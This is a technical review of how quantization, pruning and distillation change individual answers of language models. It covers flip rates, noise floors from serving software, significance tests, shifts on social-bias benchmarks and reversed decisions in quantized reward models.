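A small example shows the third step. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Moving one, two or four percentage points from the first answer to the second gives a total variation of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. The KL divergence is 0.0002, 0.0008 or 0.0033, so it roughly quadruples each time the shift doubles.

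The flip rate is roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence, so a method that halves KL divergence removes only about 30% of the flips. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. For Google's Gemma-3 models, for example, this cut KL divergence to between 29 and 57% of its level under ordinary rounding, but the flip rate fell only to between 55 and 77% of its level, almost exactly as expected from the square root.

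The square root also makes KL divergence hard to compare between texts. Reports usually give its average over all tokens, which doesn't show how unevenly it is spread. Suppose that every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.04, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have 0.16 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.04. But the square root is 0.2 for every token in the first text, and 0.4 for only a quarter of the tokens in the second, which averages 0.1, so we would expect about half as many flips in the second text. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text and GSM8K to the second, because the models are nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution, and a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence.

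For a single model and text, KL divergence ranks compression methods reliably. It ranked the worse method higher in only 0.2% of Felicio's comparisons. This fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that KL divergence and flips had a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU.

The ratio of flips to total variation is near one because most compression methods disturb a model's scores much as undirected noise would. When Felicio simulated such noise using only the original models, the simulated ratio was typically within about 3% of the measured one. No theorem requires a ratio of one. Felicio proved that an answer can flip only if total variation is at least half the margin, but that bound would allow several times more flips than compression causes.

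A method that disturbs the scores differently can break the pattern. Deleting Laya's last layers did so because it lowered the model's confidence but mostly kept its options in the same order. On familiar questions, Khan and Tiwari found a typical ratio of only 0.07 flips per unit of total variation for layer deletion, compared with 0.92 for rounding, which is close to Felicio's figure. Rounding caused 1.83 flips per unit on the public questions, where Laya had been close to a tie more than half the time. Felicio also found somewhat low ratios on computer code for one new model, Mistral-Nemo, with a median of 0.91. Distilled models have not been tested.

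### The same number of flips, very different damage

For a few uses, the flip rate directly affects efficiency. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them, keeping each token that matches its own choice. Each disagreement wastes some computation but doesn't change the final text. When Felicio ran speculative decoding in ordinary serving software, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1 to 2%.

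In most other uses, the harm depends on which tokens changed. Writing "so" instead of "therefore" usually matters less than writing a 7 instead of a 9 in the middle of a calculation. Fan and colleagues tried to tell such cases apart. Where an original and its quantized version preferred different tokens, or nearly did, they forced each token in turn and let the quantized model write a short continuation. They then used the original to measure how far the two continuations had diverged. Many of the changed tokens barely affected what followed. The difference between the two models' probabilities at the changed token correlated only weakly (0.23) with the later effect.

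They also tried calibrating the quantized model to match the original evenly across everything it wrote. The first disagreement came 3.5 tokens later on average, but accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. Their proposed method focuses on the choices that change the continuation most, and it usually scored higher than the existing methods they compared it with.

Dutta and colleagues' earlier GSM8K results also suggest that models with similar flip rates can differ in how much accuracy they lose. The 4-bit versions of Llama2-70b and its chat variant both flipped about 18% of their answers, yet one lost two points of accuracy and the other gained one. Felicio reports a much larger difference for Gemma-3-4B. Two pruning methods moved the model equally far from the original on GSM8K text, with a KL divergence of 0.10 each and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest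 weights, lowered accuracy on the problems by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes the activations into account, raised it by 4.8.

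## How many answers change when nothing was compressed

A language model can change its answers even when its weights stay the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, and 331 of its 25,282 answers (1.3%) switched between right and wrong. Running the same weights on other hardware or with other serving software raised the rate to as much as 2.8%. Retraining a network from scratch changes far more answers. One could therefore object that the flips counted after compression are ordinary noise and are weak evidence about compression itself.

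Testing this objection requires comparing how many answers to the same questions change with compression and without it (the noise floor).

### Why identical weights can give different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If a program adds 1 to 256 in this format, the result rounds back to 256, and the same happens when it adds another 1. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258. A network performs a huge number of additions for each answer, so a different order shifts its final scores slightly, which can change the answer when the top two scores are nearly equal.

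Several things affect the order:

- **Serving engine:** the program that runs the model and handles requests. Engines such as transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp do the same calculations with different code.
- **Kernel:** the routine that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. An engine may have several to choose from.
- **Batch:** the group of requests that an engine processes together. Its size can change how a kernel splits up the sums.
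- **Restart:** some engines time several kernel settings at launch and keep the fastest, so two servers with identical settings can end up calculating differently.

In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and got exactly the same scores whenever they repeated an input under the same conditions. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size never changed a label. In the 16-bit format BF16, it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 57 percentage points, though labels changed mainly where the top two classes were nearly tied.

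The largest observed effect came from padding rather than rounding. Engines add blank tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, these blanks came first and shifted the position number of every real token, so the network received a different input. This changed the label in about a fifth of comparisons. Numbering positions from the first real token fixed the problem, so some apparent noise is a software fault.

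### Changing one thing at a time

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the floor for two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). These models choose from a fixed list of options, for example which of 77 intents a customer's message expresses. The researchers ran the same 2,400 public questions each time, changed one thing, and counted every answer that differed:

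| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
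| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM (FP8) | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The kernel row shows how easily an engineer could change answers by accident. The transformers library selected this kernel based on which software packages it could load, and the version used here did not report which kernel it was using.

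The 4-bit formats changed about 4 to 7 times as many answers as the largest source of noise on the same model. Blagojevich and Sunderland had expected this, but they had not expected most 8-bit effects to be distinguishable from noise too. They registered five predictions before analysing the quantized results, and in the two that failed they had underestimated the effect of 8-bit quantization relative to noise. The first was that FP8 would change no more answers than a restart of the 16-bit model, but on the 9B model FP8 changed 51 and the restart changed none. The second was that switching engines would change at least as many answers as 8-bit quantization, but switching changed 6 or 8 and quantization changed 21 or 51. Both predictions also failed on the 27B model.

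Three of the 32 comparisons between an 8-bit format and a source of noise showed no clear difference, and all three involved Q8_0. On both models, Q8_0 changed about as many answers as restarting the 4-bit model in vLLM did. That matters little to someone who runs Q8_0 in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing. On the 27B model, there was also no clear difference between the effect of Q8_0 (25 flips) and that of switching to llama.cpp (16 flips). An engineer who moves that model from transformers to llama.cpp and quantizes it to Q8_0 at the same time can't tell which step caused the flips.

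Subtracting the number of answers that change without compression from the total does not isolate the effect of quantization. On the 9B model, FP8 changed 51 answers compared with the 16-bit model in the same engine, but only 47 compared with the original in transformers. The second comparison also includes the change of engine, but fewer answers differ because the two changes cancel on some questions.

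The restart figures are the least certain, since most come from a single pair of runs. When the researchers started the 27B model's 4-bit version a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. The first run had compiled its calculations from scratch and processed more questions, and either difference may have contributed to the larger gap. The effect of quantization varied much less. The three runs differed from the original model in transformers on 137, 139 and 137 answers.

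All these measurements come from one machine and one family of models, and noise can be much larger elsewhere. According to Kasa and colleagues, Pape and colleagues found that switching engines alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

### Six fewer right answers, 436 new mistakes

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran the quantized models on the full set of 31,275 questions. These are the 27B model's changes from the original in transformers:

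| Format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| FP8 | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Q4_K_M lost the least accuracy of the four, only 0.02 percentage points, but it changed nearly twice as many answers as FP8 and made 436 of them worse.

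Noise can't explain most of the 1,000 answers that changed with Q4_K_M. Switching the 16-bit model to llama.cpp changed 156 answers, so when both models run in llama.cpp, they must still differ on at least 844 of the 1,000. For Q8_0, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 108 out of 264.

### Noise in longer answers

The Clef models only pick an option. Noise should cause more flips when a model writes out its reasoning, because an early change can affect later steps. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,380 mathematics, knowledge and programming problems.

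Rane tested seven serving settings that would not change the output if computers did arithmetic exactly. They include prefix caching, which reuses calculations when several requests begin with the same text, and speculative decoding, in which the model checks drafted tokens. Rane compared these settings with restarts, with the same requests in a different order, and with 8-bit rounding of either the weights or the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

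| What changed | Correctness flips |
|---|---|
| Restart | 1.38% |
| Order of the requests | 1.72% |
| One of seven "exact" settings | 1.47–1.78% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 3.36% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.38% |

The seven settings flipped about as many answers as reordering the requests did, so the objection holds for them. These flips still affect users. On one word problem, prefix caching led the model to add a word to a sentence, and its answer changed from 26, which was right, to 13. But 8-bit rounding flipped about twice as many answers as reordering. Compared with one run of the original, the 8-bit cache corrected 63 wrong answers and made 61 right answers wrong.

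The floor also depends heavily on answer length. On MATH500, where solutions can be very long, reordering the requests flipped about 6% of answers and 8-bit weights flipped 7.1%, so noise almost hid the effect of quantization. On MMLU, the rates were at most 0.4% and 2.6%. Kübler and colleagues' rerun fits this pattern, since 328 of its 331 flips were on difficult mathematics problems.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Rane found that reordering flipped 1.3 to 1.6% of answers. Dutta and colleagues had found that 12 to 14% of answers flipped with 8-bit models on the same benchmark. They used different models and software, but noise of the size Rane measured would explain only a small part of their result.

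Rane then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however the engine groups the requests. Restarts, reordering and all seven settings now produced identical text on every problem. The 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of the answers, and 8-bit weights flipped 3.43%. This is the strongest evidence against the objection, because quantization still changed answers after the noise was removed.

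Removing the noise can slow a model substantially. Rane's model ran about 4% slower with these kernels, but Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured a 45% drop in output speed on a larger chip handling 32 requests at once.

Lu and Ni also measured the floor in KL divergence. Different kernels shifted the output distribution of Qwen3-8B by 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Rounding that model's weights to 4 bits shifted it by 29.7 nats, even on shorter texts. But 8-bit rounding shifted another model, Mistral-7B, by only 0.13 nats, which noise between two server setups could hide.

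Anyone who can't remove the noise needs several runs to estimate it. Any two of Rane's three restarts differed on 25 to 62 answers. When Rane used the smallest of these differences as the noise floor, the test wrongly rejected the third restart, even though nothing had changed.

### Testing for a loss of accuracy

Kübler and colleagues argue that developers should test accuracy rather than count flips, because answers flip even when the model is unchanged, and there is no obvious number of flips to expect. If a change to the model leaves accuracy the same, about as many answers should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. McNemar's test checks for this balance, and their version tests only for a drop in accuracy.

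The test can distinguish between models with similar flip rates. It detected no drop in accuracy in the first 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct described earlier, whose gains and losses were almost equal. Storing the original model's KV cache in 8 bits gave a similar flip rate, 9.0%, but lost 1,241 right answers and gained 1,042. Fair coin tosses would produce this many losses only about once in 60,000 tries, so the accuracy drop of 0.79 percentage points is almost certainly real.

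Pairing the answers makes this possible. Both models answer the same questions, so most of the luck in choosing the questions affects them equally. Treating their scores as independent would overestimate the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case. Even with pairing, a given loss is harder to detect when there are more flips. At the usual 5% level, the smallest loss that the test flags is roughly

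1.645 × √(flip rate / number of questions).

On 25,282 questions, that is 0.12 percentage points when 1.3% of answers flip and 0.31 when 9% do.

The test can't detect balanced changes, so it would not flag the Q4_K_M version of the 27B Clef model, which is the correct result for accuracy. Pooling many tasks can also hide a loss in one of them. Another 8-bit version of Llama lost 577 answers and gained 549 overall, which is unremarkable, but it lost 17 and gained 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests that evaluate each task separately, and both flagged this model.

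A small test can miss a real loss, so finding no significant loss does not show that there is none. Rane used an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the whole plausible range of its accuracy change is within one percentage point of zero. The 8-bit KV cache passed, although it flipped twice as many answers as reordering did.

Kübler and colleagues treat the first 8-bit Llama model's 8.7% flip rate as a probable false alarm, which is reasonable if only accuracy matters. But that rate is three times the rate they got from any change of hardware or software, so the model's behaviour did change. Rane's result also partly answers their objection that nobody knows how many flips to expect from an unchanged model, because the expected number was zero with batch-invariant kernels.

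### Retraining from a new random seed

Restarts are a poor baseline for a distilled student, because it has different weights from its teacher. A better one is how often two networks disagree when engineers train them in the same way from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured this for several image classifiers:

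| Image set | Average accuracy | Disagreement between two training runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% |

They also trained a smaller network repeatedly with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The resulting networks never disagreed when trained on CPUs, but they disagreed on 3.7% of images when trained on GPUs. Tiny differences in the GPU calculations grew during training, and the weights had diverged within 100 steps.

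The retraining floor varies just as much for text. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) further trained one pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, on each of 13 tasks, using five seeds per task. Pairs of these models agreed on 98.1% of film-review sentences, but on only 67.6% of questions in COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. The models averaged 73.2% accuracy on COPA, so they would have agreed on about 61% of questions if their errors were independent. Model size may matter too. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while the smallest models did not.

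Stanton and colleagues' distillation results look weak against this floor. Their ImageNet student disagreed with its single teacher on 14.5% of images, about the same as the 15.2% for Bhojanapalli and colleagues' retrained networks, which had similar accuracy. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Stanton and colleagues' control with an independent teacher.

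The amount of disagreement that retraining causes would be far too lenient a standard for a quantized copy, because the copy starts with the original's weights. The NVFP4 version of the 27B Clef model disagreed with its original on 4.8% of questions, which would be excellent for a retrained network. But the alternative to deploying the quantized copy is to keep running the original, and restarting the original in vLLM changed only 0.17% of answers on the smaller test.

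A pruned network that receives more training needs to be compared with the original after the same extra training without pruning. In Zhang's experiment, that training alone changed 10% of the answers, and a control that used only a restart or a new random seed would not have shown this.

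## Quantized models whose bias score stays the same

Accuracy can stay the same because corrected answers offset new mistakes. Social bias scores can hide changes in the same way, since they also summarise many responses in one number. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Hua, Lotfi and Chen quantized ten language models in five ways each and compared the 50 quantized versions with the originals. Four of the methods used 4 bits per weight and one used 8. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

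PostTrainingBiasBench combines 13 existing bias datasets into a benchmark of 85,823 questions. For each question, it compares the original model's response with the quantized version's. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly.

### What counts as a biased response

In nine of the datasets, the model chooses from a list of options. One of these is BBQ, which asks questions about people that can't be answered from the text provided. For example, the text might mention a grandfather and grandson both trying to book a taxi by phone, and the question might be which of them struggles with phones. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The grandfather is the stereotyped answer, and the grandson is the anti-stereotyped one.

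Hua and colleagues calculate the BBQ score by multiplying the share of answers that name someone by a measure of how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. The formula simplifies to

bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

The bias score is a net count, like a difference in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 600 "can't tell", 250 stereotyped and 150 anti-stereotyped answers, for a score of 0.10. If quantization turns 50 "can't tell" answers into stereotyped ones and 50 stereotyped answers into "can't tell", the score is still 0.10. The score also stays the same if 100 "can't tell" answers become stereotyped and another 100 become anti-stereotyped, although the model now guesses on 60% of the questions instead of 40%.

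In the other four datasets, the model writes its own text. The researchers' conference poster, *How does post-training quantization (PTQ) affect social bias in large language models*, gives an example from one of them, CEB-Conversation. Two people complain about overbearing grandfathers who slow everyone down, and the model has to write a third person's reply. The original model wrote that it is wrong to generalise about a whole age group. The quantized version added to the complaints by mocking a grandmother who is always talking about the old days.

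Another language model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the first reply safe and the second unsafe. The dataset's score is based on the share of safe replies, so it stays the same if another reply changes from unsafe to safe.

### How many responses changed

Where the overall score did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on IAT, a word-association test. The 21% figure comes from FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations. Llama Guard labelled the replies.

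Llama Guard makes mistakes, so a graduate student checked 200 pairs of replies from other datasets without seeing its labels. The student agreed with 64% of its "change" labels and 88% of its "no change" labels. Hua and colleagues conclude that the flip rates on some datasets are upper bounds, but they overlook the changes that Llama Guard missed. If the same error rates applied to FMT10K, false alarms would make up about 8% of all pairs and missed changes about 9%, so the true flip rate would be about 23%. The share of missed changes is probably below 9%, because the student's "no change" pairs came from questions on which Llama Guard had labeled another pair as a change. The measured flip rate of 21% could therefore be too high or too low.

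A bias score that counts as unchanged may still have moved slightly. FMT10K has 1,655 questions, split across six categories, such as age and religion, that the researchers score separately. With about 276 questions per category and 21% of responses flipping, a change of up to five percentage points could easily go undetected.

### Uncertain responses change more often

On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues measured how uncertain the original was before quantization. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each option's tokens, so that longer options would not be at a disadvantage, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and, in its scaled form, 1 when all options are equally likely:

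H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k,

where p_i is the rescaled probability of option i and k is the number of options. They called a response highly uncertain if H was above 0.66 and confident if it was at most 0.33. With two options, a 95% to 5% split gives 0.29, and a 70% to 30% split gives 0.88.

These are the shares of responses that changed to a different option:

| Dataset | Highly uncertain responses, share of all | Changed, highly uncertain | Changed, medium | Changed, confident |
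|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 22% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| StereoSet (continuing a passage) | 84% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| IAT (word associations) | 99% | 17% | 5% | – |
| SocialStigmaQA (advice about stigmatised people) | 0% | – | – | 0% |

Uncertain responses changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. This fits the earlier finding that answers with small margins flip most easily.

The method of measuring uncertainty may explain part of the difference between datasets. SocialStigmaQA asks questions such as whether to stop one's children from visiting a home where someone has autism, and the options can be as short as "yes" or "no". IAT asks the model to pair words, such as "Ben" and "Julia" with "home" and "management", and each option contains two pairings. If two options are ten tokens long and one is 100 times as likely as the other, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities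 reduces that ratio to about 1.6, a split of 61% to 39%, which counts as highly uncertain. Some IAT answers that look like near ties may therefore be firm preferences.

To test whether uncertainty causes flips, the researchers further trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model on BBQ questions before quantizing it. One version learned to prefer "can't tell" over the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, while another learned to be less certain. Greater uncertainty led to more flips after quantization. The second version is better evidence that uncertainty itself matters, because the first learned the correct answer as well as becoming more confident.

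### Fewer bits, larger models

On average, 2% of the 8-bit versions' bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9 to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Hua and colleagues seem to be comparing these rates when they report that 4-bit models had four to six times as many behavioural changes. The rates are for whole scores, so they don't show how many more individual responses flipped.

Larger models were not consistently more stable. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of scores that changed fell on some datasets and rose on others. Models of about the same size also differed, with 2% of scores changing for Qwen2 7B and 9% for Ministral 8B.

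Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer flips in larger models on exam questions. They counted individual answers and tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A larger model may also assign higher probability to its answers on factual questions without doing the same for its responses to stereotypes.

Quantization can also change which model looks least biased. On FMT10K, one 4-bit method moved Qwen2.5 3B from fifth place to first and Llama 3.2 1B from second to fourth.

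### Changes for different social groups

A score for a whole dataset can also hide a group for which the model became more biased. In these results from BBQ, the last column subtracts the share of responses that became unbiased from the share that became biased:

| Quantized versions | Group | Questions | Responses flipped | Net change towards bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Men | 732 | 16.1% | +1.6 |
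| All 50 | Short people | 64 | 9.4% | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, all methods | Nigerians | 40 | 27.0% | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, all methods | Short people | 64 | 25.9% | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, simple 4-bit rounding | Men | 732 | 39.1% | +18.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, simple 4-bit rounding | Women | 1,664 | 35.0% | +17.0 |

Much of the cancellation happens within a single group. Across all 50 versions, about 8.9% of responses about men became biased and 7.2% became unbiased.

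Changes for different groups can also cancel each other. A typical quantized version of Qwen2.5 14B gave about four more biased responses about Nigerians and about seven fewer about short people, or two or three fewer in total. But BBQ has 29,238 questions here, so even without cancellation these two groups would barely affect the overall score. Hua and colleagues do not break unchanged scores down by group, so their results don't show how much of the cancellation happens between groups.

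The paper's abstract reports that bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by 14.1% for others. Those two figures come from different models, so they can't have cancelled out in either model's score. In the model with the 18.6-point increase, bias rose almost as much for women as for men, so the increase should be visible in an overall gender score.

The largest changes for small groups are the least certain, because the researchers picked the most extreme results from many groups. On FMT10K, for example, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B became 60 points more biased on questions about Asian people, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20 to 100 points.

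### Does quantization make models more biased overall?

Hua and colleagues found that when a bias score changed significantly, it was about as likely to improve as to get worse. Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues reached a similar result in *You Never Know* (2024) for CLIP models, which match images with text.

Other researchers did find that quantization shifted bias in a particular direction. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that quantization consistently made models less fair in tests covering five languages. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that quantization slightly increased stereotypes in generated text but reduced toxic language. In one of its tests of gender bias, quantization usually changed the accuracy gap between questions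 about men and women by less than three points. On BBQ, however, quantization significantly increased bias about religion and, in some models, about gender.

Some of these findings may be compatible, because counting new biases is different from measuring the net change. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) found that 2.5 to 5.6% of test items developed new biases at 4 bits, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. At 3 bits, 6 to 21% of previously unbiased items became biased. These figures count only new biases, so overall bias could have risen by much less if other items became unbiased.

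Newer models may change fewer answers on multiple-choice tests when quantized. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compressed Qwen3.6-27B to as little as 1.1 bits per weight, and every quantized version still answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. Two models with that accuracy can disagree on at most about 6% of the questions.

But the same models often used stereotypes in their own writing. Ferrara gave them open-ended requests in eight languages and used other models to judge the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged stereotypes in 23.8% of the 4-bit version's answers and 26.6% of the most compressed version's, while a smaller judge from the Qwen family flagged only 4.2% and 7.8%. The choice of judge affected the result far more than compression did, and Ferrara treats any increase with compression as provisional. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how often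 a model, quantized or not, will bring up stereotypes unprompted.

### When the original was nearly undecided

Hua and colleagues always took the most probable option or next token, so random sampling can't explain the flips. But they don't report running the original models twice, so they have no measure of how many answers would change between identical runs. The 13 to 14% flip rates on BBQ and IAT are much larger than the effects of restarts and changes of hardware or software in the previous section. Noise could account for more of the 21% flip rate on FMT10K, where the replies are longer.

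Recording only the most probable answer can also make a tiny change look like a complete reversal. Suppose the original model gives a biased answer 51% of the probability and an unbiased one 49%, and quantization swaps the two figures. The recorded answer changes from biased to unbiased. But if the model picked its answers at random according to these probabilities, about 51 of every 100 answers would be biased before quantization and about 49 after it.

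The flip still matters to someone who relied on the recorded answer. If a developer's tests found that the original gave unbiased advice about a neighbour with autism, that result may not hold for the quantized version. An unbiased answer to someone else also doesn't help the people affected by a new biased one. But in a near tie the original was already unreliable, and a slight rewording of the question might have changed its answer too. Tests that checked only the top answer missed this weakness, and quantization exposed it.

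Not all the flips were near ties. With two options, the "highly uncertain" category includes answers that the model preferred by as much as 83% to 17%. On BBQ, about 60% of the changed answers came from the medium category, which includes both clear preferences and exact ties. With three options, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% give an entropy of 0.56, and an exact tie between two options, with the third ruled out, gives 0.63. The margin between the top two options would separate these cases.

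Some flips in longer text also reflect a loss of competence. In one published example, Llama 3.2 1B wrote a coherent article about the difficulties transgender veterans face. Its 4-bit version rambled about a Paralympic swimmer, cited an implausible law and made up a quotation linking gender surgery with HIV. The benchmark records this as a change from unbiased to biased, just as it would if the model had switched between two almost equally likely answers.

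## Quantized reward models that pick different winners

A flipped answer in a bias test may mean that a near tie went the other way, or that the model can no longer write sensibly. Counting flips doesn't distinguish these cases. To find out whether a changed decision does damage, one has to look at how it affects whatever depends on it. This is easier with reward models, because other programs act on their decisions.

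A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people (or an automatic check) preferred. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, the usual method treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response is better:

P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)).

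If response a scores 3 and response b scores 1, the model puts the probability that a is better at 88%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them, called the margin.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N = 64, the reward model has to score 64 responses for each answer the user gets, so engineers often quantize it to reduce the compute required.

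In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav measured how 4-bit quantization changed the decisions of eight reward models and how often this changed the result of a selection. Six were Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other two, called GRM, were trained with a different method.

### Sixty decisions worse, fifty-nine better

The first test used 2,985 pairs of responses from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model is right about a pair if it scores the better response higher.

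The clearest case is a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters, quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format from *QLoRA* (2023). NF4 spaces its 16 values so that each would be used equally often if the weights followed a bell curve, which puts most of the values near zero. The original model got 88.41% of the pairs right and the NF4 version got 88.38%. They disagreed on 119 pairs, of which the original got 60 right and the NF4 version got the other 59.

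The original model got about 2,639 decisions right and 346 wrong. Quantization flipped 2.3% of the right decisions and 17% of the wrong ones, so the gains and losses balanced.

These are the results for all six Skywork models in NF4 and with simple rounding to the nearest 4-bit value:

| Parameters | Flips, NF4 | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips, simple rounding | Change in accuracy (points) |
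|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.8% | −2.08 | 12.3% | −4.96 |
| 1 billion | 4.0% | −0.03 | 7.0% | −1.54 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.6% | −0.97 | 6.2% | −3.32 |
| 3 billion | 2.4% | −0.90 | 3.0% | −0.34 |
| 4 billion | 1.2% | −0.44 | 2.3% | −0.60 |
| 8 billion | 1.2% | −0.20 | 1.6% | −0.74 |

Across models and methods, quantization flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions. It flipped fewer in larger models, with one exception. GPTQ, which uses sample data to choose how to round, flipped 7.7% of decisions in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but 9.2% in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the layers the researchers checked in the larger model, GPTQ's output error was about a third that of simple rounding, but GPTQ still flipped more decisions than simple rounding did.

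In Shewale and colleagues' results, accuracy often revealed that quantization had changed a model, but it was a poor guide to how much. This is a more mixed picture than their claim that accuracy barely registers these changes. They tested four quantization methods on each Skywork model, for 24 combinations. McNemar's test found a significant loss of accuracy in 19 of them, or 15 after correcting for multiple tests. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, simple rounding turned 258 right decisions wrong and only 110 wrong decisions right. It flipped 30% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, but accuracy still fell because the model started out 88% accurate and so had far more right decisions to lose.

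The number of flips also depends on the 4-bit format. The widely used quantization library bitsandbytes defaults to another format, FP4, according to Hugging Face's *4-bit quantization*. FP4 flipped 7.0% of the 1-billion-parameter model's decisions and lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. An engineer who tested NF4 and then deployed the default would get nearly twice as many flips.

### The chance that a comparison flips

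As with exam questions, most of the flips were close calls. Shewale and colleagues describe them with the bell-curve model from the section on quantized language models, in which quantization disturbs each margin at random and a preference with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ).

σ is the standard deviation of the change in margin between the old and new versions when both score the same pairs. Measuring it doesn't require counting any flips, so the formula can predict how many there will be.

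For the 1-billion-parameter model in NF4, σ was 0.87 on half of the benchmark pairs. If the original scores two responses 5.0 and 4.0, the margin is 1.0, or 1.15σ, and the chance that the quantized model reverses their order is Φ(−1.15), about 1 in 8. If the scores are 5.0 and 2.0, the margin is 3.45σ and the chance is about 1 in 3,500.

Averaging these chances over the other half of the benchmark gives a predicted flip rate of 7.3%, but the actual rate was 3.8%. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, though usually by a smaller margin. For the 0.6-billion model with simple rounding, it predicted 15.7%, compared with an actual rate of 12.5%. Shewale and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the disturbances had heavier tails than a bell curve, so a few large ones may have raised σ while most were smaller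 than σ suggests.

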